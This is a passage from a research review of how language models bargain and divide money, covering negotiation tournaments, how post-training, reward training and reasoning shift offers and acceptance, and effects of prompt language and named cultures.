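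More recent models rarely accept a deal that loses money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts among nine models, including GPT-5.2. The weakest group accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. The strongest models also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest.

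The models still reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. How they divided the gain depended heavily on which company made them. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. If all the models had copied a single human concession pattern equally, their shares would not differ this much.

Neither tournament included people. The most relevant 2026 comparison is by Kirshner and colleagues, who, according to Liang and Xu, found language models more inclined than people to agree. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) summarizes the same study as showing that the models otherwise bargained much like people, with greater efficiency but less equal outcomes. The early surrender seen in small models has therefore become less of a problem, but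 the inclination to agree seems to remain. It is still unclear whether the strongest current models time their concessions as people do.

### Explaining the mismatch

One possible reason models recite tactics and then lower a rejected bid is that their training text contains plenty of advice about opening offers but few complete records of real haggling, with its refusals and counteroffers. Training on negotiation transcripts changes their behavior. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on negotiations written by DeepSeek-R1, and the models' share of the gain roughly doubled, although they closed fewer deals. Oh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open OpenAI model on model-written dialogues that people had preferred. The model's deal rate with several products on offer rose from 65.3% to 93.1%.

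These results show that examples help, but they don't show that a lack of examples caused the problem, because fine-tuning could also compensate for a habit that came from later training. The early agents built by Lewis, He and their colleagues learned from thousands of human bargaining dialogues and still conceded too fast, so more transcripts alone may not be enough.

Training models to please users could explain their tendency to agree. Qian and colleagues suggest that models learned from cooperative conversations in which avoiding friction earned approval, though they did not test this. Bergemann and colleagues provide more direct evidence that rewards can make models more likely to agree. After fine-tuning their Qwen models, they applied reinforcement learning, which brought the deal rate back up but eroded the gains in surplus. They attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish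 between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. However, their training was specific to bargaining, and ordinary assistant training may work differently.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a large Qwen model negotiate the price, color, warranty and other terms of a car. Sellers tended to move toward the buyer's inferred preferences, while buyers moved away from the seller's. General agreeableness should soften both sides, so this pattern looks more like the behavior of a shop assistant and a customer. The model could have learned those roles from human text, from assistant training or from both.

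The remaining explanation is that models track the other side's limits poorly. In ten dialogues examined by Oh and colleagues (2025), only one of the GPT-4o buyer's 48 sentences of private reasoning was about the seller's costs, profits or likely next move. Prompting the buyer to think about these things raised its average score from 1.12 to 1.64 out of 3. The model could evidently reason about the seller but seldom did so unprompted.

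Cosentino and colleagues' results suggest that the larger problem is using knowledge of the other side's priorities. They gave some agents a ranked list of those priorities and ran 100 negotiations per condition. The informed agents described the priorities accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably benefit from knowing them. When only the seller had the list, its average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for the ideal deal, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the deals more efficient.

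A list of priorities differs from a reservation price, so this does not settle whether models track limits well. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test that. Models bargain with a simulated opponent whose hidden limit, urgency and attitude are known to the researchers. The model has to infer these from offers and messages in one condition, receives the best estimate the evidence allows in another, and receives the true values in a third. If a model still concedes too much when it knows the opponent's exact limit, poor tracking cannot be the reason. Running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version would show how much of this excess concession comes from assistant training.

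## What post-training changes

A base model and its post-trained version share their pretraining, so any difference in how they bargain must come from post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs from 23 model families on how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games.

### Predicting what people do

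The decisions came from four kinds of game. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round, as in Rubinstein's model, and people made 1,788 decisions to accept or reject. In the price negotiation (1,182 decisions), a person could also walk away and trade with an outsider for no gain. In the persuasion game (3,180), people decided, usually over many rounds, whether to trust a seller who knew the quality of the goods. The other 3,900 decisions came from ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. All the opponents were language models, but in the first three games the interface gave the opponent a name such as "Alice" and did not reveal that it was a model.

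For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. They took the model's probabilities for the allowed answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. A model's score was the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. They dropped a pair of models from a game if the allowed answers received less than 80% of the probability in either model, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. That left 235 of a possible 480 comparisons.

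| Game | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

Prompt format does not explain this. Base models still won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the post-trained models had learned. In bargaining and price negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten prompt wordings, including ones that told the model to be selfish or to care about fairness. The gap was wider for larger models. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

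The result reverses when there is no history. In the first round, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in price negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, they lost 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on a separate set of 2,416 one-shot matrix games, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Their predictions for the one-shot games were closer to the Nash equilibrium than those of base models, and people's choices in these games were also fairly close to it.

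Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model from what people do toward what people approve of. The two are similar in a simple one-shot choice, but after several rounds people retaliate, return favors and hold out in ways that a rater might not endorse. The post-trained models did not do worse everywhere, as they should have if post-training had simply damaged them. Another possible reason they mention is that one-shot games are common in textbooks, so post-training may reinforce textbook answers that happen to be right.

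The study measures how well models predict human choices, not how they would play themselves. The models never made an offer, and someone else made the earlier moves in each game. Correlation also ignores how often a model accepts offers overall. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.9 for every offer that people accepted and 0.8 for every offer they refused. Its correlation with the human decisions is 1, yet it would accept four out of five of the offers that people refused. A base model whose predictions correlate well with human decisions can therefore still have an acceptance threshold far below the human one.

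Even so, the results show that pretrained weights contain a good deal of information about how people respond to a history of offers, and that the post-trained model makes less use of it. This weakens the explanation that models haggle oddly because their training text contains too few complete negotiations to learn from, since at least some of the relevant patterns are present after pretraining. But Shapira and colleagues tested only acceptance and refusal, and deciding whether to accept a price is easier than naming the next one.

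### Base models as players

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, some trained to follow instructions and some not, on stories about dividing something. In the dictator stories, the model chose between a generous, an equal and a stingy split. In the ultimatum stories, it decided whether to accept a stingy offer.

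Larger instruction-trained models chose equal splits and refused stingy offers more often than smaller ones, while size made little difference among base models. Chan and colleagues conclude that instruction training plays a crucial role, because if larger models were simply better at capturing the fair dealing described in their training text, the larger base models should have shown the same trend.

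That conclusion is reasonable, but a flat trend is weak evidence that base models lack the norm, because a base model that doesn't understand multiple-choice questions would pick almost at random at any size. Shapira and colleagues found that base models are very sensitive to format. The probability on the allowed answers fell from about 90% to below 10% when the prompt did not end in a structured form for the answer. A fairer test would let the base model continue a story in which someone is about to name a split.

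The refusals are also hard to explain with the Fehr–Schmidt model. Chan and colleagues could not write convincing stories in which refusing an offer also cost the proposer money, so in their version only the responder lost anything. For an offer s below half, accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s) to the responder. Refusing leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with 1 − s, which is worth −a(1 − s). The difference is

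s − a(1 − 2s) + a(1 − s) = s(1 + a),

which is positive for any positive offer. A responder who merely dislikes unequal outcomes would therefore always accept. The larger instruction-trained models may instead have picked up the idea that people should not put up with an insulting offer, which is common in everyday writing. If so, newer models have moved a long way from it, since several of them accept $1 out of $100.

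Chan and colleagues also gave the models personas. The largest instruction-trained model made far fewer equal splits when told it was a self-interested game theorist. Telling it to be altruistic, wise or "tough but fair" made little difference compared with no persona, so its default behavior was already close to its behavior under those personas. Zhang and colleagues' later Llama model likewise gave nearly as much by default as when the prompt called it generous.

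More recent comparisons suggest that post-training does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-trained models on situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a person's preference. After instruction training, Llama allowed personal preferences much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward following the norm. The situations were not bargaining games, but the result is a reason not to assume that post-training has a single effect on fairness.

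### How reward training shifts a distribution of offers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from where it started. For a model that makes offers x, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × D, where D = sum over x of new(x) · log(new(x)/base(x)).

Here base(x) is the probability of an offer before this training, new(x) is its probability afterward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

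At the best solution, moving a tiny amount of probability from one offer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(x) − β · log(new(x)/base(x)) to be the same for every offer, where r(x) is the reward. Solving for the new distribution gives

new(x) ∝ base(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Each offer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.) In this invented example, β is 1 and rewards are higher for offers of half or more.

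| Offer | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2 | 2.96 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The average offer rises from 42% to about 48.6%. The offers also become more uniform, and the share of 20% offers falls from one in five to about one in 24.

The penalty keeps this model from offering 50% every time. Always offering 50% would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, leaving 1.08. The distribution in the table has an average reward of 1.74 and a penalty of 0.19, leaving 1.55.

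Even very strong reward training preserves some of the starting model's preferences. Offers of 50% and 60% get the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 4 to 1 however small β becomes. As β approaches zero, the lower offers disappear and the average approaches 52%. The 60% offer would become more common than the equal split only if its reward were higher by more than β · log 4, or about 1.39 in this example. An offer with zero probability before training stays at zero.

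The formula describes the ideal result of this kind of training, which real training only approximates. Direct preference optimization aims at the same result without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its ideal result is a model that gives exactly the answers in the training examples. In most pipelines, "base" in the formula means the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may already differ a lot from the pretrained model.

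The formula can also be reversed to infer the reward from an offer's probability before and after training. The implied reward is β · log(new(x)/base(x)) plus a constant. A researcher could use this to estimate how strongly each step of Olmo 3's post-training favored each offer. However, the calculation gives an answer for almost any two models, so it does not show that anyone rewarded generous offers. The model might have become more generous because raters liked polite answers to unrelated questions.

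Shapira and colleagues use the formula to explain their results. They argue that raters seldom approve of retaliation or bluffing, so training lowers the probability a model assigns to these moves, which it needs to predict what people do in later rounds. The explanation fits the data, but they did not measure the rewards that any of the 120 pairs received.

### The dispute over which stage matters most

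Researchers disagree about which stage of training determines the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is mainly supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen base models on two sets of example conversations. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

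Post-training changed the models' answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, its probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points.

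Preference training usually changed models' values less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built a dataset whose paired answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's stance. Some shifts on standard data were larger, though, and one method raised support for climate action by 27 points.

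Results from Olmo 3 suggest a larger role for preference data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage with 43,960 requests, each of which put two of 265 values in conflict, and ranked the values by how often they prevailed. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when values related to safety rose, and direct preference optimization, when they fell. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking little, probably because Olmo's rewards came from checkable tasks rather than human preferences.

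Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted the changes during preference optimization from the data alone, before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They found that most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so an apparent shift in many values may only reflect a lower refusal rate. Similarly, in bargaining, a model that has become less likely to refuse in general might accept lower offers without changing which splits it rates as fair.

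Other researchers find that differences from pretraining persist. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reward models, which are language models that developers retrain to score answers. Each model scored single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. When asked about good things, the Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did.

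The difference between love and freedom also appeared in the probabilities of the Gemma and Llama models before any post-training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the same preference data. The gap narrowed with more data, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training.

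In the tilt formula, the starting model supplies base(x), and it also influences r(x) if the developer builds the reward model from the same model family. If that base model strongly associates good conduct with equal sharing, the reward model could therefore give equal splits higher scores, reinforcing the association, even if the raters never compared two ways of dividing money.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data between two base models, OLMo and T5. They trained each model on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, three times per combination, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including loss aversion and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number someone has just mentioned). Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than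 models with the same instruction data. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

The groups in this study were only loosely separated. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so training text may not be the only reason they behave differently. Still, anchoring is one of the biases most relevant to haggling, because the first price named often affects the final price.

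These findings are compatible because some concern how much a model changes during a stage, and others concern why two finished models differ. Suppose two base models offer an average of $30 and $40 out of $100. The same supervised fine-tuning raises their offers to $44 and $51, and the same preference training then raises them to $47 and $53. Supervised fine-tuning changed both models more than preference training did, but the $6 difference between the finished models comes entirely from pretraining, since everything afterward was the same.

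The studies also measured different things, namely opinions on political topics, responses to conflicting values, scores for single words and errors in judgment. None of them involved asking a model to divide money, so applying their results to offers requires a further inference. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left the influence of pretraining for later work. Itzhak and colleagues' method could easily be applied to offers. Researchers could swap the fine-tuning data of two base models and see whether the four resulting models' offers group by pretraining or by fine-tuning.

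### When training favors one answer

The amounts people give in the dictator game vary widely, while many post-trained models give exactly half almost every time. This may be partly because post-training exaggerates whichever view is more common in its data.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models simply reflect their training data. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They trained three base models on eleven datasets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. If a model simply reflected its data, training on a set with 70% of one group's answers would make it agree with that group about 70% of the time. On questions covered in training, the models agreed with the majority group more often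 than that group's share of the answers.

The tilt formula gives one way this could happen. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend an equal split or a split by contribution, and 60% of raters prefer the equal split. If the reward for each answer is the share of raters who prefer it, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the odds for the equal split become exp(2) to 1, so the model recommends it 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, that rises to 98%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also found strong amplification after supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no rewards.

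Amplification was strongest when training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning or ended with direct preference optimization, and weaker when training ended with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the actual mix in the data.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a preference once a model had learned it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers worked regardless of the model's starting point. Direct preference optimization on a balanced set left a strong preference mostly in place, and removing it took a clear majority of opposing answers. For a developer who wants to undo an equal-split habit, the choice of method may therefore matter as much as the choice of examples. (How well deliberately added pretraining text survives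 these steps is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training a model toward one answer can also make it harder for users to get a different one. They used everyday dilemmas between two cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. For each of six value conflicts, they trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested each copy throughout training.

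With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. At first they could still argue for the other side when told to, but as training continued, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the instruction. They lost more of this ability when the penalty for leaving the starting model was weaker, as the tilt formula would suggest.

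When the models failed, it was usually because they could no longer identify which of two answers matched the requested value, not because they resisted the instruction. Training them only to recognize the matching answer restored much of their ability to follow instructions and mostly left their default unchanged. This suggests that the knowledge was still largely in the models but had become harder to use.

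These results offer one explanation for why Yadav, Lan and colleagues' "greedy" and "selfless" ultimatum players were less extreme than expected. They also make personas a less reliable test of what a model learned from human text, because a heavily post-trained model may play a miser badly even if its pretraining text contained many misers. However, Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many goals. Einwiller and colleagues, for example, found that small changes in the prompt considerably changed how much some models gave.

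Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to avoid a single default. The developer sets how often each view should appear, and training increases the reward while keeping the model's answers close to those proportions. In an early test, the method raised the reward for one value and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target. A model trained this way on questions about dividing money might recommend equal splits in some ambiguous cases and splits by contribution in others.

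### Reasoning, giving and punishment

Many recent models also learn to reason at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested how this affects generosity. The title refers to an older finding that people who decide quickly in a public goods game contribute more than those who take their time, although researchers still debate what it means.

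The first experiment tested GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game with four players. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it was prompted to work through five or six steps first, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so some of the drop may come from the content of the steps rather than from reasoning itself.

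Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, using 100 trials per game. The table gives the average dictator gift and the share of public goods trials in which the model contributed.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Gift without | Gift with | Contributed without | Contributed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 100% | 2% |
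| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% | 99% | 93% |

Gifts fell in all four families. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it tests one model with a feature on and off, whereas o1 and GPT-4o may differ in many other ways. Claude's gifts fell by 9 points, but it contributed almost as often as before.

The results for punishment were mixed. In the ultimatum game, where a refusal counts as punishment, the average acceptance threshold was 10% for GPT-4o and 7% for o1, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The threshold was 10% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1, and Claude's also rose with reasoning. In another game, an onlooker could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person badly. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials, o1 in 59%, and DeepSeek-R1 in all of them.

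"Greed" is a misleading word for some of these results. People give about 28% in the dictator game, so the reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek were closer to the human average than the models that gave half. DeepSeek-R1's threshold of 22% is also near the level at which people often refuse. This may be because reasoning lets a model recall the published experiments, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the texts that Polachek and colleagues printed. The resemblance is limited to the average, because DeepSeek-R1's gifts had a standard deviation of about 4 points, while human gifts range from nothing to everything.

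In a ten-round game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions declined over the rounds. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate settled below 50%. But o1's play was not simply selfish, since it contributed more when its partners did.

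*Corrupted by Reasoning* found a similar pattern in another version of the public goods game, where players could choose to join a group that punished those who did not contribute. Models without built-in reasoning joined more often than reasoning models, earned more in total and almost never withheld their money.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a repeated game. Their cooperation depended more on their partner's strategy than that of older models without reasoning. In another game, where cooperating is in each player's own interest, the reasoning models cooperated every time, which the older ones had not done. This suggests that reasoning makes models better at following incentives, and in the dictator game the incentive is always to keep the money.

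Zhang and colleagues found another reason to doubt that generosity is the automatic response and selfishness the considered one. In their small Llama model, most of the features linked to fairness were more active on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, while features linked to self-interest were common in tasks with and without such reasoning. However, the model did not reason before choosing its gift, so this evidence concerns which parts of the network are involved, not what happens when a model thinks for longer.

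In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all seem to have given exactly half in the dictator game, so the drop in giving is not inevitable either. If those models reasoned before answering, their other training must have outweighed any effect of reasoning on how much they gave. The branch of Olmo 3 that had reinforcement learning without example conversations or preference data could help separate the two effects, because a change in its offers would show what training on reasoning does by itself.

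## Language and culture

Most of the offers and concessions described so far came from prompts in English. A model might bargain differently in another language, such as Korean, or when an English prompt names a culture, for example by telling the model that it is Korean. These changes may not necessarily make the model bargain more like Koreans do, and checking whether they do requires data on Korean bargainers. Researchers have tested the effects of language and of named cultures several times but have seldom compared the results with how people bargain.

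### Bargaining in Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models play 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or earlier. In each language, each model played each game against every other model 30 times in each role, for a total of 360 plays per game. The table gives the results for an ultimatum game over 100 units.

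| Language | Offers accepted | Average opening offer | Standard deviation of opening offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 11.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 13.5 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 13.6 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 15.4 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and opening offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in any other language. Games also lasted about half a turn longer in all three Indian languages.

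The gap between English and Gujarati was probably smaller in completed deals than in acceptance rates. Sinha and colleagues count only the second player's acceptances, and some games seem to have ended with the first player accepting a counteroffer. The two players' average payoffs add up to 98.3 units in English and 93.9 in Gujarati. If the players always divided 100 units and got nothing without a deal, about 98% of English games and 94% of Gujarati games ended in a deal.

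It is hard to attribute all of this to language, because the prompts also differed. The system prompt was always in English, but for the Indian languages it included the line "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly," which the English games did not have. The words "bargain" and "negotiate" could by themselves have made the players haggle for longer. They cannot explain why Punjabi offers were lower than Hindi ones, because both conditions used the same line. Punjabi offers also stayed lower when the line was reworded in two ways and when it was written in the language's own script. They averaged 37.4–41.1 across the different versions, compared with 41.4–46.4 for the other languages.

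The effect of language was much weaker in a price negotiation game. The buyer and seller had 20 units of gain to divide. The seller's average share was 7.1 in English and 7.9–8.2 in the Indian languages, but the differences were not significant. The choice of model mattered far more. In English, GPT-4o kept at least 19 units as a seller, while GPT-3.5 kept less than 1.

Nearly all of these price negotiations ended in a deal, with slightly higher rates in the Indian languages than in English. However, the rates cover 350 of the 360 English games and only 308 of the 360 Punjabi ones. If the missing games ended without a deal, the deal rate would be higher in English (94%) than in Punjabi (85%).

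None of this is evidence about how Indians bargain, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders in Asia refused ultimatum offers more often than Americans did, so the lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi is in the same direction, but "Asia" is too broad a category for a close comparison. The Indian village experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied is not a good comparison either, because its instructions urged people to make low offers.

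### Haggling in Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, as both buyer and seller. They translated twelve CraigslistBargain advertisements into Korean but kept the American locations and dollar prices. Each side had a private target price. The researchers also varied whether the seller urgently needed cash and whether the prompt called for a cooperative buyer, a headstrong one or neither. They attempted 432 negotiations and had to drop two.

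Overall, the model reached a deal in 52.5% of English negotiations and 77.3% of Korean ones. The neutral buyer is the best guide to the model's default, because its prompt contains no instructions on how to bargain.

| Condition | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral buyer, seller not in a hurry | 4 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral buyer, seller needs cash | 14 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

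Only 4 of the 36 English negotiations ended in agreement, which is low for a model family that usually reaches agreement. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit and walked away, typically within eight turns. In Korean, the buyer walked away in 13 of the 18 failures, and one other ran out of turns. The size of the language gap therefore depends partly on how the buyer interprets "target price", and the Korean phrase may sound more flexible.

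Most of the difference arose during the haggling. Averaged over all conditions, buyers opened at almost the same price in both languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar measure concessions as a fraction of the gap between the buyer's and seller's targets. With targets of $70 for the buyer and $100 for the seller, sellers would come down about $10.50 more in Korean than in English, and buyers would go up about $2.60 less.

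The final prices are harder to interpret because the Korean and English deals came from different conditions. On average, deals in Korean closed a quarter of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, while those in English closed about halfway. When the buyer was neutral and the seller was in no hurry, the averages were almost identical, at 0.25 of the distance in Korean and 0.27 in English, though the English average comes from only four deals.

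Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash. Its deal rate rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, and from 22.2% to 36.1% with a neutral buyer. Sellers again conceded more in Korean. The uncertainty interval for the overall increase is 0 to 28.7 percentage points, so this is modest support.

Politeness is one possible explanation. According to a language model's labels of the transcripts, sellers softened their refusals and counteroffers 11.7% of the time in Korean and 3.6% of the time in English. Because the model continues the text of the conversation, polite phrases may make a concession more likely. If so, the language changes the price even if the model has learned no Korean norm about prices. Repeating the experiment with negotiators who exchange only numbers would test this. Shah and colleagues tried that in English and found little change, but English sellers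 used fewer polite phrases to begin with.

Switching a model from English to another language has varied effects. It lowered acceptance in the Indian ultimatum games and raised the number of deals in Korean. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured something close to an acceptance threshold by asking six models whether they would accept between €0.10 and €1,000 for an inconvenience, such as lost time. The amount they required was nearly always higher in other languages than in English, sometimes up to a hundred times higher. The only exceptions were GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese. Local living costs did not clearly explain the pattern, and speakers of two languages are very unlikely to differ a hundredfold in what they would charge for the same delay.

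### Naming a culture in the prompt

Many researchers study culture by assigning a model a cultural identity in an English prompt. This takes less work than translating everything, but it is a different experiment from prompting the model in another language.

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) had eight models answer 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. The models answered in each of twelve other languages, and in English after being told they were native speakers of those languages. In a separate task, each model had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and finding a less direct approach. Models recommended confrontation in 34.1% of cases in English without a persona, 32.3% in English with a native-speaker persona, and 28.8% in the other languages.

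The persona thus produced a shift about a third as large as the language did. The two methods still agreed to some extent, since the languages in which models recommended more confrontation were often those whose personas also led models to recommend more. Poor translation does not seem to explain the gap. When Won and Hu kept only the questions whose translations were closest in meaning to the originals, the direction of the difference stayed the same in all twelve languages. They did not test which method comes closer to the advice real speakers would give.

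Prompting in a culture's language and naming that culture can have opposite effects. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, ChatGPT-4o rated how depressed a person was. Its ratings were 1.5 points higher when the key message was in English than when it was in Chinese, but 2.3 points higher when the people in the story were Chinese and lived in China than when they were Americans in the United States. Using a Chinese persona as a substitute for the Chinese language would therefore have given the wrong direction for the language effect.

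The best-known claim about language and culture comes from Lu, Song and Zhang's *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), which Dolan (2026) summarizes in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 psychological questionnaires and short tasks, with 100 runs in English and 100 in Chinese for each. In Chinese, both models' answers put more weight on relationships and groups and more often explained people's behavior by their circumstances. An English prompt that began "You are an average person born and living in China" produced answers much like the Chinese ones.

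In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to reproduce these results with eight newer models and many more questions. They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments. Some models shifted on some tasks, but none did so consistently.

This weakens the original claim without refuting it. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. They also required models to justify each answer, which may have changed the answers. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. If naming China has the effect that Lu and colleagues reported, that instruction alone could have removed the difference between the two languages.

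Neither team tested bargaining, but their results matter here because a greater concern for relationships would be a natural reason to concede more, as Gemini did in Korean. That reason is weaker if the concern depends on which questions are asked. Human evidence only slightly supports the link. When Jiao and Zhao primed Chinese participants to think in collectivist terms, the participants accepted more ultimatum offers but did not make more generous ones.

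### Simulated societies and field data

The clearest comparison between a named culture and real people uses the small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built what they call synthetic cultural agents for five of these societies, and for the Yanomami of the Amazon, whom no one had tested. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

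A program searched the web for descriptions of each society, and GPT-4 condensed the most relevant passages into a profile. The researchers gave the profile to GPT-3.5 and told it to answer as a representative member of the society. They asked it for a yes or no to each possible offer from 0% to 100% of a day's wage, in steps of ten percentage points, rather than asking it to name an offer, and repeated each question 100 times.

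| Society | Most common offer in the field | Offer the simulated proposer approved most often | Offers refused in the field | Offers of 10–30% refused by the simulated responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 5% | 54% |
| Orma | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
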